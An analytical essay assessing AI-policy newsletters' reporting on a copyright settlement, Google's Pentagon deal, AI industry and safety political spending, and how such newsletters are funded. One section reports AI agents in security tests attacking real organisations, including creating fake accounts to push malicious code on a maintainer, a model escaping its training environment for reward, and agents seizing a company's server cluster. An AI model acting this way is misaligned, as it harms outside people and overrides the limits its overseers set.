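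US copyright law lets the owner of a registered work claim $750 to $30,000 per work without proving any loss, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, but many were duplicates or books whose owners hadn't registered them in time. The settlement covered about 482,000 books.

| Amount per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|
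| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million |
| About $3,100 (settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $72.3 billion |

The highest total was more than the company's $61.5 billion valuation in its March 2025 funding round. Even $14.5 billion would have been about four times the $3.5 billion it raised in that round. When Lovely published, nobody had settled how many books would count. Seven million books at the highest rate per book would have come to more than $1 trillion.

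So "could bankrupt it" was a fair description of the risk. Bankruptcy wasn't the most likely outcome, because a jury could have chosen any amount in the range, and Anthropic could have survived an award near the minimum. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. Anthropic had already won on training, so it probably wouldn't have agreed to pay that much unless it took the risk of a much larger award seriously.

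The settlement doesn't prove Lovely right, though. "Potentially" covers both a 1% chance and a 50% chance, and Anthropic's survival is compatible with either. Readers would have had something to check if he had put a probability in the headline or said how large an award would have ruined the company. His prediction about reshaping the industry is also hard to judge, because other AI companies now know what one set of pirated books cost, but a settlement doesn't bind other courts.

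### Google's deal with the Pentagon

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified work for any lawful government purpose. The Information broke the story. Celia Ford's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, published in Transformer on 30 April, credited that report and described the reaction inside the company.

Ford's most important new claim came from an unnamed DeepMind researcher, who told her that senior managers had repeatedly insisted Google wouldn't give in to the Pentagon's demands and had asked staff to trust them. If so, Google broke a spoken promise to its employees. The claim is plausible but unconfirmed, since Ford doesn't quote a message, give a date, explain why the source was anonymous, or say whether Transformer asked Google about it.

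Other details are better supported. Google didn't tell employees when it signed the deal, and they learned of it from news stories shared in group chats. The closest it came to an announcement was a note in an internal newsletter from Kent Walker, its president of global affairs. The note supported the "consensus" on lawful use of AI but didn't mention a deal. The DeepMind researchers Andreas Kirsch and Alex Turner publicly criticised the contract under their own names.

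Many of the staff knew that Google was negotiating, so "blindsided" is too strong a word for them. On the day of the signing, more than 600 Google employees sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter opposing classified work, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Fortune (2026) quoted Turner as saying he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. They were surprised that Google signed without telling them, and perhaps that it signed at all after what managers had said.

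In a later account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a researcher who had opposed the deal recalls asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to use his influence to stop it, but doubts that Dean did. This supports Ford's description of employees lobbying their leaders, but it doesn't confirm that managers gave the assurances.

Transformer reported that Google had accepted the same terms as OpenAI and xAI. The contracts share the phrase about lawful purposes, but their terms are not all the same. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) says Google's contract is reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. Ford explains why later in the Transformer article. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that the contract says Google's models "should not" be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight,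 which places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. The contract also appears to require Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use.

Google pledged in writing not to build AI for weapons after employees forced it to abandon Project Maven, a drone surveillance programme, in 2018. It dropped that pledge in February 2025, so the Pentagon deal didn't break it. Ford covered the Maven protest but not the pledge. Including it would have shown readers that Google had changed its policy more than a year before the deal that angered its staff.

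### AI agents that attacked real targets

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real targets during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Lovely covered the institute's case in Obsolete on 5 August, in an article titled *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control of Rogue Hacker AIs*. His site accurately categorises the article as "Analysis", since nearly all of its facts came from the institute's 35-page report and the two companies' disclosures.

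The institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The security researcher Bruce Schneier also quotes these figures in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, an agent mistook a real open-source project for part of the test. It created fake accounts and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

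Lovely's explanation was that companies train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which also rewards cheating when cheating works. Models are now capable enough that a shortcut can mean hacking a real organisation. He supported this with an interview from his book and an estimate by the safety researcher Tim Hua that an earlier version of Mythos broke out of its training environment about 10,000 times and was probably rewarded for it. According to Anthropic, that model tried to reach the internet in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in roughly one in five attempts. Hua's estimate therefore implies about 100 million episodes, and could be far off if the number of episodes is wrong.

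A simpler explanation is that the institute set up the test badly. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, reported that the institute had switched off some of the models' cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access. It also hadn't told the agents to stay away from outside targets. Martin, who took a calmer view than Lovely, stressed that a safety test had again caused the problem.

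Lovely reported these facts too, but argued that the models' training should have made such an instruction unnecessary. The worst case supports him, because the agent ruled out one method in its log on the grounds that it would cause real-world harm, then later wrote that the consequences were "genuine" while continuing the attack. The difference between models also suggests that the setup doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. But all the runs used the same challenge, so the gap might be different on another task.

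Lovely relied even more on other outlets in September. Obsolete's *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* mainly argues that OpenAI made its Astra model more capable with a training technique that also made the model harder to understand, a claim Lovely credits to The Information. He cites OpenAI's own report that a group of agents seized control of a cluster of the company's research servers, and adds that OpenAI hasn't explained what this involved or let outside investigators examine it. The headline, "OpenAI Just Made It Worse", presents the training claim as settled, although the article qualifies it with "reportedly".

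## Following AI companies' political money

A lab's voluntary safety promises matter less once lawmakers set binding rules, and both the AI industry and its critics spent heavily in the 2026 US midterms to influence which lawmakers get elected. The main group on the industry's side is Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025. Its largest donors are Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Anthropic gave $20 million to the main group on the other side, Public First Action, which wants stronger AI safeguards.

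Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that can campaign on issues without naming its donors and can spend money on elections as long as this isn't its main activity. It funds three super PACs. Leading the Future is a super PAC with an affiliate for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. It also funds a 501(c)(4) called Build American AI.

### The records and their gaps

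Reporters can follow some of this money without a source inside either group, using four kinds of record.

| Record | What it shows | When it appears | What readers can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) | A super PAC's donors, and its spending for or against each candidate | Large spending within a day or two, donors weeks or months later | Who gave to a nonprofit that then gave to the super PAC |
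| Federal lobbying disclosures | Who paid which lobbyists, how much, and on which bills | Every quarter | What the client asked for, and which officials the lobbyists met |
| Nonprofit tax returns | Income, spending, officers and grants | Up to about 11 months after the year ends | Donors' names |
| Google's and Meta's advertising libraries | The ads, who ran them, and rough figures for cost and views | While the ads are running | What the ads achieved, and any spending elsewhere |

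Disclosure delays can extend past an election. Leading the Future's first filing covered 15 August to 31 December 2025, so its first donors stayed off the public record until the new year. The group reported receiving $50.3 million, about half of the $100 million or more it had announced at launch. Build American AI launched in October 2025 and, with the usual extension, could lawfully file its first tax return in mid-November 2026, after the midterms.

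Advertising libraries are much quicker, and they let reporters compare what one group tells different voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat. Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting "against MAGA", while another ad called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom American Mission backed, a "MAGA warrior".

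Sometimes a newsletter reports that expected spending is missing from public records. In March 2026 Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) run by a former White House deputy chief of staff, announced plans to spend $100 million promoting President Trump's AI agenda. For Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*, published that June, a reporter checked the FEC's website and found that a PAC with the same web address as the nonprofit, and one of the nonprofit's directors as treasurer, had closed. The reporter also found no donations to other PACs and no ads on Google or Meta. A spokesperson replied that the group's plans had never involved that PAC. The reporter acknowledged that the money might still come before November. That caveat was warranted because a 501(c)(4) can spend a lot on issue campaigns before it has to report anything.

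### Build American AI's 500,000 supporters

In February 2026 Build American AI announced that it had signed up more than 500,000 supporters. According to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026), the group said these supporters were calling congressional offices, signing petitions and writing to Congress, and that it wanted a million supporters by the end of May.

Veronica Irwin looked into the list for Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, published in mid-March. In Google's and Meta's data, she found ads asking people to help the American AI industry "beat China" by leaving their contact details. By the start of March, the ads had 10 to 12 million views and had cost $500,000 to $600,000. Irwin concluded that the ads appeared to be the main way the group had built its list.

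That is an inference, since the libraries don't record how many people signed up, but the ads' purpose makes it a good one. If the ads produced all 500,000 names, each name cost a little over a dollar, and one view in every 20 to 24 led to a sign-up, a very high rate for online advertising. So the group may have found many of its supporters in other ways, or the list may contain names it bought or borrowed. Irwin didn't do this calculation, which would have given her a reason to ask where the names came from.

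She connected the group to the super PAC through election filings, which showed that Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025. That is close to what the ads cost, but neither record shows that the money paid for them. Build American AI also had other money. By August 2026 it had about $50 million in hand, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), and outsiders can't tell where most of it came from.

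Neither group addressed Irwin's questions. She quoted an opponent, Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First Action and called the list "vaporware". But she also pointed out that his group claims to be fighting "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor, Anthropic, was worth $380 billion.

Irwin acknowledged that paying for ads to find supporters is normal in American politics, but she objected to the word "grassroots". Her objection holds up well. Some of the ads called for Congress to act, while a template letter on the group's website asked legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". People who signed up after seeing those ads might not have agreed with the letter.

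Later revelations about the group came mostly from other reporters. In May, Taylor Lorenz wrote in WIRED that a marketing agency working for Build American AI was offering influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to warn about Chinese AI. Such payments don't appear in Google's or Meta's ad libraries, and Lorenz learned of the offers because the agency tried to recruit her. In June, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous X accounts that Lorenz and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had exposed.

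### American Resolve and its consultancy

In January 2026, Hashim looked into Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI. Leamer was already well known in Washington as head of the Digital First Project, which described itself as a nonprofit working for wider internet access and "market-friendly policies". Congressional committees and the White House had quoted him. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reported that the Digital First Project didn't legally exist. When Hashim asked, Leamer said it was a project within another nonprofit, American Resolve.

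A vice president at Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy, set up American Resolve in 2022, when Leamer was also a vice president at the firm. Hashim read American Resolve's tax returns on a free website run by the news organisation ProPublica.

| Year | Income | Spending | Paid to Targeted Victory | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $505,000 | $266,405 | $200,405 | 75% |
| 2023 | $547,000 | $399,473 | $344,038 | 86% |
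| 2024 | Not reported in the article | $157,500 | No breakdown | Unknown |

The headline's phrase "most of its money" is right for 2022 and 2023, when the consultancy received 82% of what American Resolve spent and 52% of what it took in. But the headline is in the present tense, and the most recent return doesn't show where the money went. The 2024 return does show that a Targeted Victory partner was running the nonprofit.

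Hashim went further and wrote that American Resolve "appears to be a channel for funding" the consultancy. The returns describe the payments as for "media consulting placement" and "media and field services". Firms that place ads usually pass much of the money on to whoever carries them, so Targeted Victory may have kept only a fraction, a possibility the article doesn't mention. The returns don't separate its fees from the cost of the ads. They do show that an apparently independent advocate was working through a nonprofit that his former employer's staff had created and that bought most of its services from that employer.

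The article also noted that the Washington Post reported in 2022 that Meta had hired Targeted Victory to turn the public against TikTok, and that the Digital First Project ran ads attacking TikTok in early 2023. American Resolve's donors are secret, and Hashim didn't claim to know whether Meta paid for the ads, though readers may well suspect it did.

Leamer declined to list the donors to any of his groups and accused Transformer's funders of an "ideological crusade" against American leadership in AI. Transformer printed the accusation along with a link to its donor list. Targeted Victory didn't respond.

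American Resolve is much smaller than the super PAC Leading the Future, and the story matters mainly because the same people moved on to the super PAC's network. American Resolve's secretary became president of Build American AI. Zac Moffatt, who co-founded Targeted Victory, runs Leading the Future with the Democratic strategist Josh Vlasto, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

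### The 2025 attempt to bar state AI laws

Much of the network's early money went into promoting preemption, a federal law or policy that overrides state laws. With no federal AI law, state bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act had become the main source of binding rules on frontier labs. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI would campaign for federal instead of state regulation. The group and Leading the Future then spent $10 million on ads for preemption. Transformer pointed out that they had never explained in detail what the federal standard should contain.

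Transformer's biggest story on the subject was an exclusive on 19 November 2025, when Hashim published a draft Trump executive order that would set up an "AI Litigation Task Force" to challenge state AI laws. Leaked drafts are useful to readers because states and companies can respond before the government settles the text. Trump signed an executive order about three weeks later.

In between, Congress rejected preemption for the second time. In an article on 3 December, Hashim claimed that the defeat showed the industry was "fighting a losing battle". That was true of Congress at the time, but the headline was too broad, since the industry won an order from the White House within nine days. In another exclusive on 11 December, this time from unnamed sources, Transformer reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was proposing to replace the whole text of the RAISE Act with language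 from SB 53.

Lovely, who was finishing his book, didn't cover any of this in Obsolete.

### Whether Leading the Future speaks for OpenAI

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI said it hadn't given money to any super PAC, candidate or campaign. It said the Brockmans had donated to Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations".

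Outsiders can check the first part, because super PACs have to name their donors. The filings list the Brockmans, who gave $25 million. Influence is harder to check. Later that month Transformer published text messages Leamer had sent it. On 3 May he wrote that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the "corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto, not him.

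Leading the Future's spokesperson denied that OpenAI had ever funded the super PAC or its affiliates, and OpenAI's spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had given anything to Build American AI. These denials are consistent with the texts if Leamer wrote "OpenAI" but meant Brockman, whose donation could have reached Leamer's group through Leading the Future. The texts are therefore good evidence of how a senior person in the network thought about OpenAI, but weak evidence of a payment. Transformer made roughly this point, writing that not everyone in the network seemed to see Brockman's gift as personal.

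The same article claimed that people in AI policy thought Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, had picked Vlasto to co-lead the super PAC. Neither side denied this when asked, but that doesn't confirm it, and what people in the field believed is weak evidence. OpenAI did acknowledge that Lehane had given advice while the group was being set up.

In a September article in Obsolete, Lovely gathered evidence on how Washington sees the super PAC Leading the Future. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, had written that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. Brockman had told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission. Lovely argued that OpenAI benefits from the super PAC's attacks on candidates while its executives keep enough distance to reassure employees, who are hard to replace.

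That explanation is plausible, and the May meeting at which OpenAI staff challenged Lehane supports it. Lovely's broader conclusion, that OpenAI's leaders want to "kill regulations using any means necessary", has much weaker support. Transformer reported in June that OpenAI had dropped its support for an Illinois bill shielding AI companies from liability and endorsed a stronger one, SB 315. Build American AI then endorsed SB 315 too, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against its sponsor, Alex Bores. Lovely mentioned none of this, though he could have argued that the endorsements meant little, since Build American AI's came after SB 315 passed.

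Lovely sent OpenAI his questions at 3:40pm on a Wednesday and published the next day. He told readers when he sent the questions, so they can judge what the company's silence means. Most of the story's facts were months old, so it didn't require such a short deadline.

### The Campaign Finance Tracker

Transformer launched its tracker in March 2026. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, the tracker counts super PACs' spending for or against federal candidates, transfers between PACs, and donations by employees of the major AI companies. A program collects new FEC filings every six hours and replaces old figures when a group amends them. It also traces donations that pass through an intermediary. Transformer chooses which PACs to include and sorts them into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety".

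| Date | "Pro-innovation" spending | "Pro-safety" spending |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 April 2026 | $8.15 million | $3.56 million |
| 26 June 2026 | $22 million | Nearly $28 million |

The April figures come from the tracker's front page, and the June figures from Rogelberg's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Most of the change came from the primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where safety groups spent $19 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also promised to regulate AI. Without that race, the industry's side would still have been ahead in June, by roughly $14 million to $9 million.

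The totals also depend on which groups are counted on each side. The Intercept's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) put spending on Bores at $21.3 million, not $27 million, probably because it covered only the networks of Leading the Future and Public First. A cryptocurrency billionaire funds one of the other groups that helped Bores. Sources also label the sides differently. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic as part of "Big AI" alongside OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, while the tracker puts the super PACs associated with Anthropic on the opposite side from the industry.

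The tracker doesn't cover state elections, though *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported that super PACs on both sides spent money on those too. It also leaves out lobbying and most issue advertising by nonprofits. It identifies a company's employees by the employer each donor lists, so it can miss a spouse or somebody who has recently left. But a newsroom with two reporters couldn't realistically read thousands of filings by hand, and the tracker gives them a quick way to notice an unusual payment.

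### Money from the safety side

In April 2026 a reporter asked Anthropic whether its $20 million gift to Public First Action complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Anthropic answered that it had prohibited the group from using the money to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported the answer and acknowledged that the newsletter, like Bloomberg and the Washington Post, had wrongly assumed otherwise.

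The article then suggested that Public First might be a "paper tiger", which the June totals showed was wrong. The article also understated how useful restricted money can be. A 501(c)(4) usually has to keep its election spending below half of its total spending, so every Anthropic dollar spent on public education lets the group spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

About ten days later, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* inferred from the restriction that Public First Action had other donors, whose names the public didn't know. The group had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, and none of that money could be Anthropic's. The article called this secrecy ironic for a group that campaigns for transparency, and judged Leading the Future more open about its donors. Leading the Future has since used an opaque arrangement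 too, routing more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the Intercept's analysis. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Transformer then reported that Public First Action had used the delay in election filings. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* appeared on 1 July, the day after Manny Rutinel won a Democratic primary in Colorado. Public First Action had given $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, which spent $1 million on ads for Rutinel and $1 million on ads against his opponent. The Fund had to report its own spending promptly, but it did not have to disclose the source of the money until later in July. Public First Action confirmed the payment. The reporter also asked a campaign finance lawyer about the tactic without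 naming the groups, which is a good way for a small newsroom to get expert advice while protecting its story.

These articles are as tough as the ones about the industry, but there are fewer of them. The table covers ten Transformer articles from 2026 about AI groups' political money and the people who direct it. It leaves out weekly briefings and a feature on Anthropic employees' charitable giving.

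| Main subject | Articles | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Industry side | 6 | American Resolve; Targeted Victory's role in Leading the Future; a profile of Lehane; Build American AI's supporters; Innovation Council Action; OpenAI and Leading the Future |
| Safety side | 3 | The limits on Anthropic's gift; Public First Action's anonymous donors; the payment in Colorado |
| Both | 1 | Rival polls in Bores's race |

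Two to one isn't an unreasonable ratio for the period. Leading the Future had disclosed $50 million before the safety groups had spent $4 million, and Transformer's articles on the safety side began in April, as that side's spending was starting to grow. The bigger difference is that the reporters traced careers, board seats and former employers on the industry's side, while none of the three safety-side articles does this for the people who run Public First Action, though the Colorado article does describe Rutinel's ties to effective altruism.

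Transformer's wording was also sometimes harsher on the industry than the figures justified. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the super PAC was in "dire straits" because it had reported no new donations in the previous quarter. But its network still had $34 million in cash, according to the Intercept's analysis that month. The group did go on to do badly at the polls, where most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

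Obsolete has a much smaller record to judge. It published 12 posts between late October 2025 and the end of September 2026. One of them, the article on OpenAI and Leading the Future, was about political money, and none was about donors on the safety side.

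## Paying for the reporting

Reading tax returns or comparing drafts of a bill can take days. Transformer's readers pay nothing for the result, so someone else has to cover the salaries. An AI-policy newsletter can raise money in about six ways, and each suits some kinds of story better than others.

| Source of income | What it makes easier | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Reader subscriptions | Regular coverage that one audience values, with no single payer to offend | Investigations that produce nothing for weeks, and stories for people who won't pay |
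| Grants | Slow work that few people read, published free | Planning beyond the end of the grant, and reporting on the donor |
| Paid residencies | One long project, including travel | Staying on the beat once the stipend ends |
| Freelance fees | Stories that need a large outlet's editors, lawyers or name | Anything editors don't want |
| Books | Hundreds of interviews on one subject | Breaking news |
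| Advertising | Frequent, popular articles | Critical stories about advertisers |

Editors pay freelancers for articles, so a freelancer who spends two weeks on a tip that turns out to be false usually earns little or nothing for the work, while a salaried reporter would still be paid.

Advertising is the least suitable way to fund these newsletters, because the organisations with the most reason to reach AI policymakers are the ones they report on: the labs, their trade groups and the advocacy groups on both sides. Transformer currently accepts no advertising or sponsorship, doesn't run paid-for opinion pieces and pays for its own travel to corporate events. Turning down ads probably costs it little. Even at a generous $100 per thousand subscribers, one ad in a weekly email to 11,000 people would bring in $1,100 an issue, or about $57,000 a year.

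AI companies fund journalism too. In 2023 OpenAI gave the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits for its technology. It has since promised another $5 million and $3 million in credits over two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). OpenAI and Microsoft also each gave $2.5 million in cash, plus credits, to a programme that pays for AI fellows at big-city newspapers, according to Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program for big-city dailies* (2024). Much of this money is meant to help local newsrooms use AI. A newsletter that investigates OpenAI could hardly accept it, and credits can't be used to pay a reporter.

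### What Transformer costs and who pays

Transformer grew out of a residency that Hashim began as a journalist at the Tarbell Center in 2024, which turned into a permanent job running the newsletter. Transformer is now "primarily funded" by Coefficient Giving, and its funding statement lists no income from readers. Every issue in Reletter's directory by mid-2026 was free, so Transformer has apparently never charged for its journalism.

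The newsletter doesn't publish a budget, but Tarbell's pay rates allow a rough estimate. The 2027 Tarbell Fellowship, which places journalists in newsrooms to cover AI, pays between $75,000 and $135,000, according to Tech Jobs for Good's *The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism Jobs*. Adding a quarter to the $105,000 midpoint for payroll taxes, benefits and expenses gives about $131,000 a year for one reporter, or roughly $790,000 for six people. Freelancers, software and legal advice might bring the total to $900,000.

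The real figure could be a few hundred thousand dollars higher or lower. Four of the six staff live in Britain, where journalists generally earn less than in the US, but editors usually earn more than reporters. Coefficient gave a grant of about this size, $1 million, to another young publication, the centre-left outlet The Argument, in June 2025 for journalism on economic growth and related policies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

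By the standards of nonprofit news, $900,000 is modest. The Institute for Nonprofit News (INN), a membership body for such newsrooms in North America, surveyed 412 of them, which together took in over $750 million in 2025 (*Nonprofit news outlets faced headwinds in 2025*, 2026). That is an average of $1.8 million each, although a few large newsrooms probably pull the average up. The field is growing, but INN (2026) found that the median newsroom's finances were close to levelling off. Transformer has grown from one person to six in about a year, while many of its peers have struggled to grow.

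### Tarbell's $26 million

Tarbell's income pays for fellowships, reporting grants and residencies as well as Transformer. Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, keeps a public database of AI safety grants. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists 17 grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2026, worth $25,993,457 in total.

| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
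| Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruism projects | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk | $150,000 | 1% |
| Julia Wise and Jeff Kaufman | $10,543 | Under 0.1% |
| Six people who gave through Manifund | $28,650 | 0.1% |

Tarbell's support is narrower than the figure of 11 funders suggests. The six people in the last row gave between $50 and $10,000 each through Manifund. In September 2026 the Tarbell Center returned all $28,650 it had raised there, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The database still counts the six donors, and would list five funders without them.

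Manifund's list also leaves out some funders. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* names seven others, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, Astral Codex Ten's grants programme, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. It doesn't give amounts, but even if each had given $200,000, Coefficient's share would fall only to about 84%.

Tarbell's own disclosures mostly agree with the database. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and groups at least some of them by donation size. The Washington Examiner reported that Tarbell identified Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) as its largest donor and listed the Future of Life Institute as giving between $100,000 and $1 million, which is consistent with the database's figure of $150,000.

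Tallinn's money is harder to reconcile. Tarbell put the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives, in the same band. The database lists $2.11 million from Tallinn, including $807,000 through that fund in September 2026, after the Examiner's article. The other two grants total $1.3 million, which is above the top of the band if Tarbell had already received both through the fund. The bands may apply to single years, or one of the two grants may have come after the article.

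Coefficient's $23.1 million came in five grants. Its website lists an early grant of $575,000 that the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended to Training for Good, the charity that ran the Tarbell Fellowship at the time. If that is one of the five, the other four average about $5.6 million, so at least one was larger than the combined total from Tarbell's other listed funders.

Most of the money probably came recently. The scale on the database's chart of yearly grants runs to $20 million, which suggests that Tarbell received more than $15 million in a single year, most likely 2026. In September 2025 the Tarbell Center was trying to raise another $6.4 million for the following year, to pay for 20 fellows, $800,000 in reporting grants and a staff of five at Transformer, among other things. A year later it could promise $10 million to other newsrooms.

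### How Lovely pays for Obsolete

Lovely's income comes from more places and is less predictable. Obsolete discloses that a grant from JueYan Zhang through the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund partly supports the work, but doesn't give the grant's amount or duration. The same fund gave money to Tarbell in 2024, so the two newsletters share at least one indirect funder.

He has also been a reporter in residence at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation founded by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife Pam. The residency lasts six months and comes with a monthly stipend, travel expenses and full editorial control, according to Omidyar Network's *Reporters in Residence Program*. That is long enough for a proper investigation but too short to sustain a newsletter. Brian Merchant of Blood in the Machine is another former resident.

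Small grants can fill some of the gaps. In the summer of 2026, Tarbell offered $1,000 to $20,000 for original reporting on AI, and accountability reporting on frontier AI companies was first on its list of subjects. Freelancers could apply and use the money to pay for their time (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). If a reporter costs $131,000 a year, the largest grant pays for about eight weeks of work and the smallest for two days.

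The rest of Lovely's income comes from freelance articles, his book and any paying subscribers. Obsolete doesn't publish its subscription income. Some of his interviews for the book later appeared in the newsletter, but writing the book kept him away from Obsolete for months. Freelance work competes with the newsletter more directly, because a larger outlet will usually want to publish his best story first.

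### How many subscribers would pay for a reporter

Newcomer, Eric Newcomer's newsletter about startups and venture capital, is a successful subscription business on a neighbouring beat. In early 2024 it had more than 75,000 free subscribers and more than 2,000 who paid $200 a year, according to an Axios report summarised in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*. So about 2.6% of its subscribers paid.

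Those 2,000 people would bring in about $400,000 a year at the full price, or less if some of them still paid the launch price of $150. Newcomer's revenue in 2023 was over $1 million, so more than half of it probably came from something other than subscriptions, even though its readers can charge the newsletter to an investment firm.

The same arithmetic applies to a newsletter about AI policy. From a $100 subscription, Substack keeps $10 and card processing takes roughly $3, so the writer gets about $87. The table uses the costs estimated above and assumes that the same proportion of readers would pay as at Newcomer.

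| | Cost per year | Paying subscribers needed at $100 a year | Paying subscribers needed at $200 a year | Free and paying subscribers needed at $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reporter | $131,000 | 1,500 | 750 | 29,000 |
| A team of six | $900,000 | 10,300 | 5,200 | 200,000 |

Transformer had just over 11,000 subscribers in the spring of 2026. At Newcomer's rate, about 290 of them would pay, and at $200 each they would bring in $50,000 after fees, which would pay for one reporter for less than five months. If Transformer reached its goal of 20,000 subscribers by the end of 2026, the total would rise to about $90,000, still less than one reporter costs.

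On these assumptions, Understanding AI's list of over 390,000 subscribers is large enough to support a team of six. But a very large free list may include many people who signed up casually and will never pay, so Newcomer's rate could be too high.

At a higher price of $1,000 a year, Transformer could pay for its whole team with about 1,030 subscribers. Law firms, lobbyists and AI companies often pay that much for specialist news. But the newsletter would then earn much of its income from the organisations it investigates, and many of its other readers would lose access. When Transformer published the draft executive order on state AI laws in November 2025, any state official could read it at once. Most would have had to wait for another outlet to report it if it had been behind a $1,000 paywall.

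### The October 2026 fund

Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, first reported in Semafor that Tarbell would give at least $10 million to newsrooms and AI reporting projects by the end of 2027. Tarbell had planned to start with a $500,000 pilot in 2026. The first grant, $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that Newton and Kevin Roose make with NPR, the US public radio network. NPR's reporting team on power and influence received $250,000.

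The Tarbell Center's grants will normally be between $50,000 and $500,000, though a few may be in the millions, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The article, which was drafted with AI and then edited, puts Tarbell's earlier giving at about $400,000 over four years. That figure is almost certainly too low, because Tarbell had planned to distribute $350,000 in reporting grants in 2025 alone, in addition to fellows' stipends.

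The Tarbell Center's grant fund seems well suited to independent AI-policy newsletters. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the fund's priorities, which include holding frontier AI companies to account, investigating lobbying and campaign finance, and covering AI policy in the US, UK and EU. Both new media ventures and established newsrooms can apply, and recipients make all the editorial decisions. The first open round closes on 11 December 2026.

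A grant of $50,000 would pay for one reporter for about four and a half months, and $500,000 would pay for one for nearly four years. At a newsletter with one or two writers, an additional reporter could spend a month on a story while the existing staff kept up the regular issues.

But small newsletters may not get much of the money. The grants are for "organizations, teams and series", so a writer working alone might have to present the newsletter as a new venture or propose a series. The first two grants both involve NPR. Tarbell also wants to fund investigative teams and AI sections at national outlets. These would compete with newsletters for leaks and reporters, and could offer sources and staff more security. After the first two grants, about $9.3 million remains, enough for 19 grants of nearly the maximum size.

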